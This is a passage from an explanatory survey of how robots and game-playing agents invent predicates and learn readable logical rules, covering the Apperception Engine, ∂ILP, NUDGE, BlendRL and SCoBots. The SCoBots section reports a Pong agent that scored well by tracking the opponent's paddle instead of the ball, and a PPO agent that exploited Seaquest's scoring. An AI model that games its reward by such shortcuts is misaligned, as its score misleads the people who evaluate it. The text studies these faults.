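Inventing predicates clearly helped, and in four worlds the invented predicates were about as good as handwritten ones. Liang and colleagues describe the success rates as near-perfect, but in the Coffee world the robot solved about a third fewer tasks than it did with handwritten predicates.

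The fourth column is for a robot whose predicates could use measurements such as position but couldn't query a vision-language model about an image. This robot also lacked predicates derived from other predicates, so comparing it with the full system doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. In Blocks, the full system derived Clear from On, which may account for much of its lead. The method for learning contexts also mattered, since the system solved only 12% of the Blocks tasks with the earlier method.

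Liang and colleagues also tested a vision-language model that wrote whole plans without learning. It did worse in every world, partly because its plans involved taking blocks from the middle of a stack. The same kind of model was more useful when it only suggested predicates, and the robot used its experience to filter out the bad ones.

Experience cannot fix a predicate if the model is unable to judge whether it holds. For Cover Heavy, the model sensibly proposed IsWood and IsMetal to distinguish light blocks from heavy ones, but it could not reliably tell wood from metal in the images until the researchers changed the blocks' colours. In Coffee, the model could not tell whether the jug was full, so the researchers supplied that predicate themselves. The results therefore show what the system can do in environments that the researchers had partly adapted to what the model could recognise.

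Later systems also separate proposing predicates from selecting them. In *ExoPredicator* (2025), the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro proposes predicates once, from demonstrations. The system then picks the subset that lets its planner find similar plans with less computation. *SkillWrapper* (2025) prompts a model to compare contrasting pairs of transitions. In one test, the robot had predicates for an empty gripper and a held object, and the model had to propose one for a dirty plate.

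*TANDEM* (2026) extends the approach to tasks the robot cannot do alone. A vision-language model writes action rules, and any new predicates they need, for steps that a person will carry out by remote control. The planner can then combine the person's steps with the robot's own.

### Language models without a robot's experience

In these systems, names such as "plate" and "jug" help the model a lot. *INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) tests how well language models find logical concepts without that help. Each problem contains several small worlds, mostly of 5 to 12 objects. The only predicates are the properties P and Q and the relations R and S. Some objects in each world belong to an unknown concept, and the model must write one formula that picks out exactly those objects in every world.

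The formula can use "every" and "some", which makes it more expressive than most of the rules in earlier sections. If R means "touches", S means "rests on" and P means "is a box", one possible concept is

```
for every Y: if R(X,Y), then there is some Z such that S(Y,Z) and P(Z)
```

or "everything that X touches rests on a box". A program checks the answer exactly, so the scores do not depend on anybody's judgement.

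The task has three versions. In the first, the model sees all the facts. The second adds contrasting worlds, in which the formula must not pick out exactly the labelled objects. In the third, some facts are missing, and a formula passes if they could be filled in to make it correct. Batzoglou tested 14 models. The first three columns of figures below show the percentage of problems that each of five models solved. The last two show how often their correct formulas from the first version also worked in new worlds. "Short" means at most one symbol longer than the formula Batzoglou used to create the problem.

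| Model | All facts | Contrasting worlds | Missing facts | New worlds, short formulas | New worlds, longer formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 50.7 | 78.0 | 53.0 | 97.6 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.7 | 82.5 | 78.0 | 88.7 | 15.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.5 | 79.0 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 24.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34.4 | 78.5 | 51.5 | 93.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7 | 79.5 | 58.0 | 86.8 | 20.6 |

Performance fell steeply as the concepts became more complex. With all the facts available, GPT-5.4 solved 96% of the simplest problems and 8% of the hardest. A common mistake was to replace a condition on every neighbour with a condition on one, for example by writing "X touches a box" instead of the concept above. Scores also changed quickly between model versions, so these figures may not hold for later models. Claude Opus 4.5 had solved only 8.5% of the problems in the first version of the task.

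A conventional logic solver with 30 minutes per problem scored 48.8%, 82.0% and 100% on the three versions, about as well as the best language model or better. A restricted form of ILASP, the learner of defaults and exceptions, scored 15.7% and 45.5% on the first two. It could not express conditions on every neighbour. Language models therefore had no clear advantage over a solver when the symbols had no meaning. They are probably more useful to a robot for the information they hold about objects such as jugs and plates.

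Longer formulas often did little more than list special cases. GPT-5.4's score with missing facts, for example, drops from 93.5% to 64.0% if the formula may be at most 25 symbols longer than the original. Batzoglou also compared correct answers to the same problem, to check that long formulas did not simply come from harder problems. Compact formulas matched 86.9% of the new worlds, while those more than 25 symbols longer than the original matched 12.5%.

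This is evidence for the preference for short hypotheses that Domingos criticised, but the setting favoured short formulas. Batzoglou created the problems from fairly short formulas and used the same formulas to label the new worlds. An agent in a world with more complicated concepts might not benefit as much. In the version with contrasting worlds, several short formulas could fit the same evidence, and a short formula did not always hold in new worlds. GPT-5.2 solved 82.5% of those problems, but even its short formulas matched only 7.2% of the new worlds.

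### Predicates as code and as questions

Pasula and colleagues' learner and VisualPredicator both invented the concept of a clear block. In VisualPredicator, it is a program that works roughly like this:

```
Clear(block):
    for each fact in the current list of facts:
        if the fact is On(something, block), return false
    return true
```

This is equivalent to "there is no Y such that on(Y,X)", and anyone who can read a little Python can check it. Code can also count and compare, which makes concepts such as BlocksDistributedEvenly easy to write. But a program can be long, and a reader has to follow its steps to understand it. The derived predicates also made planning harder. Standard methods for estimating the distance to a goal did not work with them, so Liang and colleagues used a cruder estimate in Blocks and Balance. The planner then had to examine over a million states for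 an average task in Blocks.

A predicate that relies on a vision-language model is different, as in this simplified version of Holding:

```
Holding(robot, block):
    if the robot's fingers are open, return false
    crop the image to the robot and the block
    return the model's answer to "the robot is holding the block"
```

The first condition is an ordinary rule, and a reader can see that the robot will never believe it is holding something with its fingers open. The last line is even easier to understand, but it does not define holding. A person who has the facts can work out whether something is clear from the logical definition, but has to run the model to evaluate Holding. Replacing the model could change the robot's beliefs even if the text of the predicate stayed the same.

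The wording can also seem more precise than it is. *TANDEM* defines IsOpen(x) as "x is open", so whether a box with its lid ajar counts as open depends on the model. A reader may assume one answer while the robot acts on the other. VisualPredicator supplies the previous image, the previous action and the predicate's earlier value with each question. This improves accuracy, but the answer may then depend on more than the current scene.

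Logical definitions also depend on something outside the logic. Pasula and colleagues defined *clear* in terms of *on*, and *on* was true if the simulator measured a downward force from one object on another. Their learner's whole vocabulary rested on a few measurements with exact meanings, whereas a vision-language model can add a new unexplained predicate whenever it proposes a question.

To trust such a predicate, a reader needs to know how often the model answers correctly. *SkillWrapper* includes a test in which two models judged each predicate in images from real robots. The test used only five images from one robot and ten from another, too few to reveal occasional mistakes.

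## A system that posits hidden objects to explain what it senses

Pasula and colleagues assumed that their robot could observe every relevant fact, but real sensors usually miss part of a scene. An object may pass behind another, or a light may depend on a switch in the next room. *Making sense of sensory input* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that fills such gaps by positing objects and properties that no sensor has reported. They call it the Apperception Engine, after a philosophical term for combining sensations into a coherent whole. The engine works from a record of sensor readings and a little information about what the sensors can report, without a target concept, labelled examples or rewards.

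### The parts of a theory

The record is a sequence of time steps, each with a set of facts such as on(a), which means that sensor a is on. Some readings may be missing. The engine's output is a theory with five parts:

- objects and predicates, including any that the engine has invented
- initial facts, which hold at the first time step
- rules that hold at every time step
- rules for change, whose heads hold one step after their conditions do
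- constraints, such as "every sensor is either on or off, and never both"

A fact stays true until a new fact contradicts it, and the constraints determine which facts contradict each other. Rules cannot name particular objects, which prevents the engine from writing a special rule for one sensor.

The initial facts and the rules together generate a complete history. A theory explains the readings if each one appears in that history at the right time. The history usually also contains facts that the sensors never reported.

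### Two sensors and ten time steps

Evans and colleagues illustrate this with two sensors, a and b. Question marks stand for missing readings.

| Time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | ? | off | on | on | ? | on | on | off | on | ? |
| b | ? | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | ? | ? |

Sensor a's own reading does not determine its next one. It is on at time 3 and still on at time 4, but it is on at time 7 and off at time 8. One theory explains this with a hidden property. Each sensor is always in one of three states, s1, s2 or s3, and it cycles through them:

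```
at every step:    on(X)  ← s1(X)
                  on(X)  ← s2(X)
                  off(X) ← s3(X)

at the next step: s2(X)  ← s1(X)
                  s3(X)  ← s2(X)
                  s1(X)  ← s3(X)
```

The initial facts put a in s2 and b in s1. At time 2, a moves to s3 and goes off, while b moves to s2 and stays on. At time 3, a returns to s1 and comes on, while b reaches s3 and goes off. At time 4, both sensors are back where they started, and the repeating cycle fits all the recorded readings.

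The theory also fills in the missing readings. At time 5, a is in s3, so its reading was off. At time 9, b is in s3, so it was off too. At time 10, a is in s2 and b is in s1, so the theory predicts that both will be on, as they were at time 1.

An agent can explain some sequences of sensor readings only by positing something hidden. Suppose a sensor is on for two steps and then off for good. A rule that turns off any sensor that is on would apply one step too early. A rule triggered by an "off" reading would apply too late, because the first such reading is the change that needs explaining. A correct theory therefore needs another property that changes while the sensor is still on, such as a hidden counter.

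### Why prediction is not enough

Many systems learn from sensor data by predicting the next reading. Evans and colleagues argue that good prediction is a sign that a system has made sense of its input, but that making sense of it means having a theory of lasting objects that obey general laws. The engine can use such a theory to predict later readings, reconstruct earlier ones and fill gaps in between, with equal priority for all three tasks.

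Explaining the recorded readings is not enough either. Suppose a single sensor alternates between on and off. If nothing prevents a sensor from being both, a theory with the initial facts on(a) and off(a) and no rules at all explains every reading, since both facts stay true forever. To exclude theories like this, Evans and colleagues require a theory to meet four unity conditions:

- **Spatial unity:** at every time step, a chain of relations connects any two objects. The relations do not have to be spatial.
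- **Conceptual unity:** every predicate appears in a constraint that relates it to alternatives, as "on" relates to "off", or that gives each object exactly one partner.
- **Static unity:** the facts at each time step satisfy all the constraints and all the rules that hold at every step.
- **Temporal unity:** the rules for change connect each time step to the next.

In his doctoral thesis, Evans (2020), in *Kant’s Cognitive Architecture*, derives these conditions from the account of experience in Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*.

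The theory of the two sensors needs two more initial facts, a relation from a to b and another from b to a, only to meet the conditions. A reader who saw them might conclude that the sensors influence each other, but according to the rules each sensor runs independently.

The conditions also depend on the designer to supply the constraint that "on" excludes "off". Without it, the engine could satisfy conceptual unity by inventing one opposite for "on" and a different one for "off", which would again let a sensor be both on and off at once.

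Even a unified theory can memorise its data. For seven alternating readings, the engine could invent seven hidden states, one for each time step, with a rule for each reading. This theory meets all four conditions, but it predicts that the sensor will stay on after the seventh step. The engine avoids such theories by searching for the simplest theory that meets the conditions.

### Finding the cheapest theory

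The cost of a theory is the number of initial facts plus the number of literals in its rules. The memorising theory costs 28, while two rules that switch the sensor between on and off, with one initial fact, cost 5. The theory of the two sensors has four initial facts and six rules of two literals each, so it costs 16. Evans and colleagues compare it with two others:

| Theory | What is hidden | Initial facts | Literals in rules | Cost |
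|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each sensor cycles through states | three states | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Readings travel round a ring of sensors | a third sensor, c | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| The sensors move across black and white cells | three cells and their colours | 8 | 9 | 17 |

In the ring theory, sensor b copies the previous reading of a, c copies that of b, and a copies that of c. At time 1, a and b are on and c is off, so a goes off at time 2. This theory is the simplest, so the engine should prefer an unseen sensor to three hidden states.

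All three theories give the same readings for a and b at every step, so the choice depends entirely on which has the lowest count. That choice is also sensitive to the setup. When Evans and colleagues ran the engine on this sequence, they included an extra object to connect the sensors, and the engine found variants of the first two theories that both had a count of 15. The count also excludes constraints and the number of predicates and objects, so an invented predicate or object adds to it only through the facts and rules that use it. Pasula and colleagues, by contrast, added a fixed penalty for each concept.

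The engine searches through templates. A template lists the available objects, predicates and variables, and limits the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. The engine starts with a small template and tries larger ones, which might add a variable, a hidden property or a hidden object. For each template, an ASP solver chooses the initial facts, rules and constraints together and returns the simplest theory that explains the readings and meets the unity conditions. Because a larger template sometimes allows a simpler theory, the engine keeps searching until its time runs out and saves the best theory it has found.

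### Results on five kinds of task

Evans and colleagues tested the engine with a limit of four hours per task. A task counted as solved only if the engine got every withheld reading right.

| Task | What the engine had to work out | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cellular automata | the next state of 11 cells that affect their neighbours | 256 | 97.3% |
| Rhythms and tunes | the next loudness of each drum or note | 30 | 73.3% |
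| Letter sequences | the next letter | 30 | 76.7% |
| Combined senses | the next readings of light and touch sensors on the same cells | 20 | 85.0% |
| Blocked views | where moving objects are while others hide them | 20 | 90.0% |

The cellular automata give the clearest case of a useful invention. The engine's input did not specify which cells were neighbours. The engine introduced a relation that meant "immediately to the right of", arranged the cells in a circle, and wrote its rules in terms of that relation.

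Evans and colleagues call the score on letter sequences human-level, but the comparison is rough because the human results they cite come from a 1986 report on 25 students and a set of problems called the "Blackburn dozen". The engine also received the order of the alphabet as background knowledge.

They compared the engine with two simple guessing rules and two neural networks, one of them an LSTM, which is designed for sequences. All four did badly. The networks had to learn each task from one short sequence, without training on the others. This is good evidence that the engine needs little data, but it does not show how a network with earlier training would have done. ILASP, the learner of defaults and exceptions, solved the two-sensor example with hidden states but ran out of memory on the automata, music and letters.

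To see what the unity conditions contribute, Evans and colleagues removed parts of the engine one at a time.

| Version | Cellular automata | Rhythms and tunes | Letter sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full engine | 97.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Without conceptual unity | 5.3% | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| Without spatial unity | 95.7% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Without the search for the lowest cost | 96.7% | 56.6% | 73.3% |

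They conclude that performance deteriorates noticeably without each of the unity conditions, but the table supports this only for conceptual unity. Without it, no fact ever contradicts another, so everything that becomes true stays true and the history soon becomes meaningless. This happens because of how the engine carries facts forward, and a system with a different method might not need the condition. Without spatial unity, the engine solved only four fewer of the 256 automata and one fewer of the 30 letter sequences. The table does not include tests of the other two conditions.

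The basic engine also handles errors in the readings badly. In one sequence, a sensor gives the same reading 19 times and a different one at the third step. To explain the odd reading, the engine posits three hidden states that count up to it. A second version allows a theory to mismatch some readings, but penalizes each mismatch when choosing between theories. On ten simple sequences, this version was still right 88% of the time with 30% of the readings mislabelled. On clean data, it needed sequences of about 30 steps to reach full accuracy, compared with 10 for the basic version.

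### Solving for perception and theory together

All these tasks began with facts such as on(a), but a camera produces pixels. In his thesis, Evans connects the engine to a neural network that turns images into possible facts, and uses the theory to resolve the doubtful cases.

The simplest version uses a network that has already learned to recognise handwritten digits. For each image, the engine keeps every digit to which the network gives a probability above 0.1. In one test, fifteen images spell out 101, 111, 121, 131 and 141, one digit at a time, and the network gives the last image a higher probability of being a 6 than a 1. The engine's theory posits three hidden cells, which the sensor reads in turn. The outer two always contain 1, while the middle one starts at 0 and goes up by one each time the sensor reads it. The sensor is on an outer cell at the fifteenth step, so the engine reads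 the last image as a 1, and no comparably simple theory would make it a 6.

In a harder version, the network starts untrained. Evans uses a binary neural network, whose weights and signals take only two values, and writes it as part of the ASP program. The solver searches for the network's weights and the theory together. A way of classifying images is acceptable only if some theory can explain the resulting facts, and the theory can use only distinctions that the network makes.

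Evans tested this on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a man pushes blocks around a grid. The input was a series of noisy images, each 20 pixels square, along with the player's moves. The network sorted each square of the grid into "empty" or one of two types of object. The engine then had to work out which object was which from one image to the next and how the moves affected them. Its best theory had 12 rules: four for the man's movements, four that define when he is pushing a block in each direction, and four for the movements of the blocks. With readable names, two of them are:

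```
at every step:    pushed_up(Y)   ← action(up), man_at(X,C), block_at(Y,D), above(D,C)
at the next step: block_at(Y,D)  ← pushed_up(Y), block_at(Y,C), above(D,C)
```

The system invented the predicate pushed_up because the images show only where things are. The rules refer to neighbouring squares rather than particular positions, so they apply to a grid of any size with any number of blocks.

The engine did not often find such a theory. Evans gave it 48 hours for each of ten recorded games. It predicted the rest of the game perfectly in three of them, and his inspection showed that one of those three theories was correct for every Sokoban map. He attributes most of the failures to games that did not contain enough information. Even the correct theory omits the rules for when a move is allowed, such as the rule that the man cannot push a block into another block, so a planner would have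 to get them elsewhere.

Evans wanted a completely correct theory because small errors accumulate in long plans. A model that is right 99% of the time at each step has about a 37% chance of being right for 100 steps in a row. A neural network he trained for comparison improved with up to 10,000 examples but never became fully accurate. The comparison favours the engine, because he ran it on a game he knew contained enough information for the engine to succeed.

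He also supplied the size of the squares, the layout of the grid and the number of types of object. In another experiment, he withheld such information. The input was a string of zeros and ones that encoded a repeating pattern of letters, and the engine had to guess how many letters there were and how many digits made up each one. A wrong guess could produce a trivial theory in which nothing ever changed, because the network allowed every group of digits to count as the same letter. The solver can adjust perception to suit the theory, so it can simplify the theory by ignoring differences in the data. Evans therefore has the engine try several guesses and keep the interpretation with the best overall score.

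### Watching without acting

In *Evaluating the Apperception Engine*, Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020) contrast the engine's hidden objects with the hidden layers of neural networks that predict sensor data. They describe those layers as a summary of the input, while the engine adds things that the input does not contain. A person can read what the engine has added and check the consequences. For example, the ring theory implies that there is a third sensor, which someone could look for.

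This readability has limits. The theory for the tune *Three Blind Mice* has 10 rules and 34 initial facts. The engine also gives its inventions meaningless names, so the reader has to work out from the rules that a symbol such as p1 stands for "pushed up". And a hidden object may be only a convenient way to shorten the theory.

An agent that could act would be better able to tell which explanation is right. Suppose it switches sensor a off at time 4, when both sensors are on. If readings travel round a ring, b will turn off at time 5. If each sensor runs through its own states, b will stay on. However, the engine only receives observations. Even in Sokoban, it was given a player's moves as part of the input rather than choosing them.

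Evans argues that it is "reasonable—in fact, we claim, inevitable" to attribute beliefs to the engine, since each fact and rule is a statement that can be true or false. But an agent's beliefs also guide its actions, and the engine's conclusions do not yet guide any actions. Evans and colleagues suggest that a reinforcement learning agent could use the engine's theories to plan, and Evans's thesis lists practical reasoning as a topic for further work.

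The amount of computation is a more immediate obstacle. The letter sequences contained about 28 bits of information on average, yet the engine needed almost 3.8 gigabytes of memory for them. The number of ways to replace variables with objects grows very quickly as variables are added. With 11 objects, three variables give 1,331 combinations and five give 161,051. Evans and colleagues propose that the engine learn in stages and reuse earlier theories as background knowledge, much as Metagol did with its string-editing tasks.

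Work published in 2022 focused on the connection with Kant. *The Apperception Engine* (Evans, 2022), a chapter in a book edited by Kim and Schönecker, presents Kant's theory of the mind as a design for a machine learning system. *Artificial Understanding* (Soeteman, 2022), a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, describes two further systems. One extends the engine with geometric logic, in which a rule can conclude that some object exists without naming it, or that one of several alternatives holds.

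## Neural agents with logical policies

The Apperception Engine's solver either includes a rule in a theory or leaves it out. Neural networks instead learn by gradient descent, which involves calculating how a tiny change in each weight would affect the network's error, then shifting all the weights slightly to reduce it. This method does not work on a rule that can only be in or out, because such a rule cannot change by a tiny amount. Before he built the engine, Richard Evans worked with Edward Grefenstette on a learner that avoids this problem by giving rules weights, so that a rule can be partly in a program. Evans and Grefenstette (2017) call it differentiable ILP, or ∂ILP, in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*. Other researchers then used the idea to train game-playing agents whose policies consist partly or wholly of weighted rules.

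### Learning rules by gradient descent

The designer gives ∂ILP a template for each predicate the system must define. The template sets how many extra variables a rule may contain and whether its body may use invented predicates. ∂ILP then generates every rule that fits. To limit the number of rules, each rule has exactly two conditions, no predicate takes more than two arguments, and no rule names a particular object. The designer also fixes the number of invented predicates in advance.

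Each candidate has a raw weight, W, which can be any number. ∂ILP turns the raw weights into shares that add up to 1:

```
share of rule i = e^(W_i) / (sum of e^(W_j) over all the candidates j)
```

Suppose that the robot with the falling objects has two candidates left:

```
A:  unstable(X) ← on(X,Y), ball(Y)
B:  unstable(X) ← on(X,Y), red(X)
```

It puts a blue object, g, on another object, t. Its camera is not quite certain of what it sees, so the facts have values between 0 and 1: on(g,t) is 1, ball(t) is 0.9 and red(g) is 0.1. ∂ILP multiplies the values of a rule's conditions, which gives 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 for rule A and 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 for rule B. (If several objects could stand for Y, it would use the one with the highest product.) The raw weights start out equal, so each rule has a share of 0.5, and the conclusion is the weighted average:

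```
unstable(g) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5
```

Then g falls, so the correct value of unstable(g) was 1. The loss for a positive example like this one is −log p, where p is the value ∂ILP gave it, and for a negative example it is −log(1 − p). Here the loss is 0.69. Raising A's raw weight would reduce the loss at a rate of 0.4, and raising B's would increase it at the same rate. With a step size of 0.5, A's raw weight rises by 0.2 and B's falls by the same amount. The shares become 0.60 and 0.40, the value of unstable(g) rises to 0.58, and the loss falls to 0.55. Popper would have discarded rule B after this trial, but ∂ILP only reduces its weight slightly.

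The example leaves out two complications. ∂ILP defines every predicate by a pair of rules and assigns a weight to each possible pair, so 1,000 candidates for each rule require a million weights, which is the main reason it needs so much memory. ∂ILP also applies its rules several times, so that a conclusion from one step can serve as a condition in the next. If a fact already has the value x and a new step yields y, the fact's value becomes x + y − xy. A second step with the starting weights would therefore raise unstable(g) from 0.5 to 0.75 without any new evidence, so an intermediate value is hard to interpret as a probability.

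After training, ∂ILP prints every rule whose share is above 0.1, a cut-off that Evans and Grefenstette call arbitrary. On tasks without errors in the data, a successful run put all the weight on one definition, so the cut-off made no difference. Training succeeded on some tasks from any random starting weights, but only 10% of runs learned to recognise multiples of three. A failed run usually has a high loss, so the user can repeat the training many times and keep the best result. When Evans and Grefenstette mislabelled 10% of the examples, the test error stayed at or near zero on five of six tasks.

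### From labelled examples to rewards

In *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Luo (2019) turned this kind of learner into an agent. They put weights on individual rules to save memory, and gave some rules actions as their heads. The value the rules give an action determines how likely the agent is to take it. If an action leads to more reward than expected, gradient descent shifts the weights to make that action more likely in similar situations.

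How the agent turns values into probabilities affects how readable its rules are. Suppose the rules give moving right a value of 0.4 and the other three directions zero. Dividing each value by the total would make the agent move right every time, so raising the value above 0.4 in training would change nothing. Jiang and Luo keep the 0.4 and spread the missing 0.6 evenly over the four directions, which gives moving right a probability of 0.55. To move right more reliably, the agent has to learn a value closer to 1. Jiang and Luo found this method crucial for learning policies that people could read.

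In the blocks world, the agent received a reward of 1 for finishing and lost 0.02 for every step before that. It trained with four blocks.

| Task | Logical agent | Neural agent | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstacking 4 blocks | 0.937 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| Unstacking 7 blocks | 0.868 | −0.980 | 0.880 |
| Stacking 4 blocks | 0.910 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| Stacking 7 blocks | 0.828 | −0.980 | 0.880 |

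The neural agent never finished with seven blocks, but it had trained from a single starting arrangement and appears to have memorised a route. In another task, the agents had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff, and in one version a random wind blew them off course. With this extra variety in training, the neural agent did better than the logical one from all three new starting points. It still failed on larger grids, where the logical agent scored well below the best possible but still reached the goal much of the time.

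The stacking policy was essentially one rule for moving blocks, built on four concepts the agent had invented. Jiang and Luo worked out that the rule moves a clear block from the floor to the top of a column at least two blocks high. They could also see that it does not apply when every block is on the floor, as at the start of the task, so the agent moves at random until it happens to build a column.

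### A neural agent that suggests rules

Templates become impractical in richer games because the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of objects and relations. *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) introduces NUDGE, an agent that finds candidate rules with the help of a neural agent that can already play.

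NUDGE starts with a very general rule for each action and adds one condition at a time. It scores each new rule by how closely its recommendations match the neural agent's choices in recorded situations, then keeps the best few and extends them. The score also corrects for how often a rule applies, since a rule with few conditions would otherwise score well by applying everywhere. After the search, NUDGE plays the game itself and learns the rules' weights from rewards, so its final policy can differ from the neural agent's.

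In the game GetOut, the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy. One of the rules NUDGE learned is:

```
0.574  jump(X) ← closeby(A,B), type(A,agent), type(B,enemy)
```

This rule makes the agent jump when an enemy is close. Other rules send it towards the door if it has the key and towards the key if it doesn't.

Delfosse and colleagues then changed the games without retraining the agents. In a larger GetOut world with five enemies, NUDGE scored 3.6 on average, while the neural agent scored −20.9, hardly better than random play. In a game about fish, the researchers changed what made a fish safe to eat from its size to its colour. They also replaced the predicate for "bigger" with one for "same colour" in NUDGE's rules. NUDGE then scored 3.3, against −0.4 for the neural agent. This shows a benefit of readable rules, since nobody could have made the same edit to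 the neural agent, but it is not evidence that NUDGE adapts by itself.

### Mixing the two kinds of policy

A rule such as "jump when an enemy is close" is too crude for games that depend on timing and aim. NUDGE did worse than random play in Seaquest, where the submarine has to shoot sharks as well as rescue divers. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, describe an agent that has both a neural policy, which works from the pixels on the screen, and a logical policy, which works from a list of objects and their positions. It trains them together and mixes their recommendations:

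```
P(action) = β × P_neural(action) + (1 − β) × P_logic(action)
```

The number β, between 0 and 1, is the neural policy's share of the decision. It changes from moment to moment, and further rules can set it. One agent trained on Kangaroo had three such rules. Two favoured the neural policy, one when a monkey was nearby (with a weight of 0.78) and the other when a coconut was nearby (0.51). The third favoured the logical policy when nothing was around the player, with a weight of only 0.11.

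Suppose a monkey approaches while the player is on a ladder, and β rises to 0.8. The logical policy gives climbing a probability of 0.9 and has no rule for punching. The neural policy gives punching 0.7 and climbing 0.1. The mixture gives punching 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and climbing 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, so the agent will probably punch. Once the monkey has gone, β falls and the logical policy again has the larger weight. Training also rewards the agent for keeping β away from 0 and 1, so that the agent keeps using both policies.

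After seeing an example set of rules from NUDGE, the large language model GPT-4o wrote the predicates, the rules and the small programs that evaluate the predicates. Training adjusted only the weights of these rules. Shindo and colleagues deliberately did not tell GPT-4o that the player can punch monkeys, shoot sharks or jump over barrels, so the neural policy had to discover those moves.

They compared BlendRL with NUDGE and with neural agents trained by two standard methods, DQN and PPO. On the scale in the table, random play scores 0 and a human player scores 100.

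| Game | DQN | PPO | NUDGE | BlendRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 98.4 | 26.1 | 112.1 | 474.4 |
| Seaquest | 61.3 | 14.8 | −3.6 | 94.7 |
| Donkey Kong | 3.5 | 28.4 | 1.7 | 48.4 |

Seaquest illustrates why the mixture helps. A player loses points for surfacing without any divers, so the PPO agent learned to stay down and shoot sharks until its oxygen ran out. BlendRL had a rule for surfacing when the oxygen is low. When the researchers removed the enemies and barrels from the games, the PPO agent earned nothing, while BlendRL still earned rewards in all three games, though its scores varied widely between runs.

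These results cover only three games. BlendRL also received a list of objects and a language model's knowledge of the game, while the neural agents received only pixels. Some of its lead may come from this extra information rather than from mixing two policies.

Mixing the two policies also changes how much of the agent's behaviour the rules explain. In Seaquest, BlendRL relied mainly on its rules at first, then increasingly on the neural policy as it reached parts of the game with more enemies, so the rules explain less of what it does there. For the neural policy, Shindo and colleagues provide importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affected a decision.

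### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

Delfosse and Kristian Kersting, two of BlendRL's designers, had already helped show how such a map can mislead. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) studied agents that play Pong, in which each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The game's built-in opponent always follows the ball with its paddle, so an agent can score well by lining up with that paddle instead of watching the ball.

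A conventional neural agent had learned to do this. It played very well, and its importance maps suggested sensible reasons for its moves. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it in the game, the agent could not even catch the ball, which was still in plain view. The map did not clearly explain this failure because it shows how much a part of the screen matters but not why.

Delfosse and colleagues found the problem, which nobody had noticed before in this well-studied game, with agents they call SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents). A SCoBot makes each decision in three stages:

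1. It lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as position and size.
2. It calculates relations between the objects, such as distance and speed, using fixed formulas.
3. It passes these through a decision tree that chooses the action.

The researchers first train a small neural network for the third stage, then convert it into the tree. The tree receives all its information as named concepts, so a person can see which ones it uses. Anyone who knows the game would be suspicious of a test on the vertical distance between the two paddles, since a player has to line up with the ball, not the opponent.

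To correct this, the researchers removed the distance between the paddles from the relations available to the agent, a step they call pruning. The agent then had to learn to play from the ball's position. They tested it in the version with the invisible opponent and in another where the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball, and they report that this guidance corrected the problem. Across nine Atari games, guided SCoBots scored about as well as conventional neural agents or better, so pruning concepts did not seem to make them weaker players in general.

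This is the best example so far of a readable policy revealing a fault in an agent's reasoning that its score had hidden, though recognising the fault still took knowledge of Pong. Pruning the distance may not fix the fault, because SCoBots can also pass the positions of single objects straight to the tree. If the opponent's height were among them, the agent could still compute the pruned distance. Pruning may also remove useful information, because a good player looks at the opponent to decide where to aim.

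### What the weights hide

Designers of these agents describe their policies as transparent because anyone can read the rules. But the weights are part of the policy too, and they can be hard to interpret. Here are four of the rules that Jiang and Luo's agent learned for crossing the grid, with its position given as column X and row Y:

```
0.990  right ← current(X,Y), succ(Z,Y)
0.561  down  ← pred(X), last(X)
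0.411  down  ← current(X,Y), last(X)
0.653  left  ← current(X,Y), succ(X,X)
```

The first rule applies everywhere above the bottom row, because succ(Z,Y) means that some number comes just before Y. The invented predicate pred means "the agent is in column X", so both rules for moving down mean that the agent should go down at the right-hand edge. Their shares come from the same total of 1 and together give moving down a value of about 0.97. However, the rule for moving right still applies at that edge, with a value of 0.99, so the agent splits its moves there almost equally between going down and bumping into the wall. The rule for moving left never applies, although it looks fairly strong, because it requires a number that comes just after itself.

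A reader can work all this out only by combining the rules, the weights and the formula that turns values into probabilities. None of the four lines shows on its own that half the agent's moves at the edge are into a wall.

Delfosse and colleagues directly tested how much the weights in NUDGE matter by keeping its rules and setting every weight to 1. In Loot, a game about opening chests with matching keys, the average score fell from 5.66 to 0.51, about the same as random play. This is a good argument for learning the weights, as they point out. It also means that someone who read only the rules would know very little about why the agent plays well.

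One response is to make the weights close to 0 or 1. Jiang and Luo's way of calculating probabilities pushes the weights towards 1, and NUDGE can drop rules with low weights after training. *ANDRE* (2026) describes a rule learner that needs no templates. It learns whether to include each predicate in a rule, negate it or leave it out, and its loss penalises anything in between. However, *ANDRE* covers learning from labelled examples, not agents. Rounding the weights also helps only if the rounded policy still works, and the experiments in *Differentiable Logic Machines* (2021) did not always produce a readable policy that worked.

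### Where the facts and predicates come from

The rules also don't show how the agent recognises an enemy or decides that it is close. Most of the experiments avoided this problem. Jiang and Luo wrote the program that turned each situation into facts, and the Atari agents that use rules got their lists of objects from ready-made software. If a neural network detected the objects instead, a person could read how the agent responds to an enemy, but not why it identified something as an enemy.

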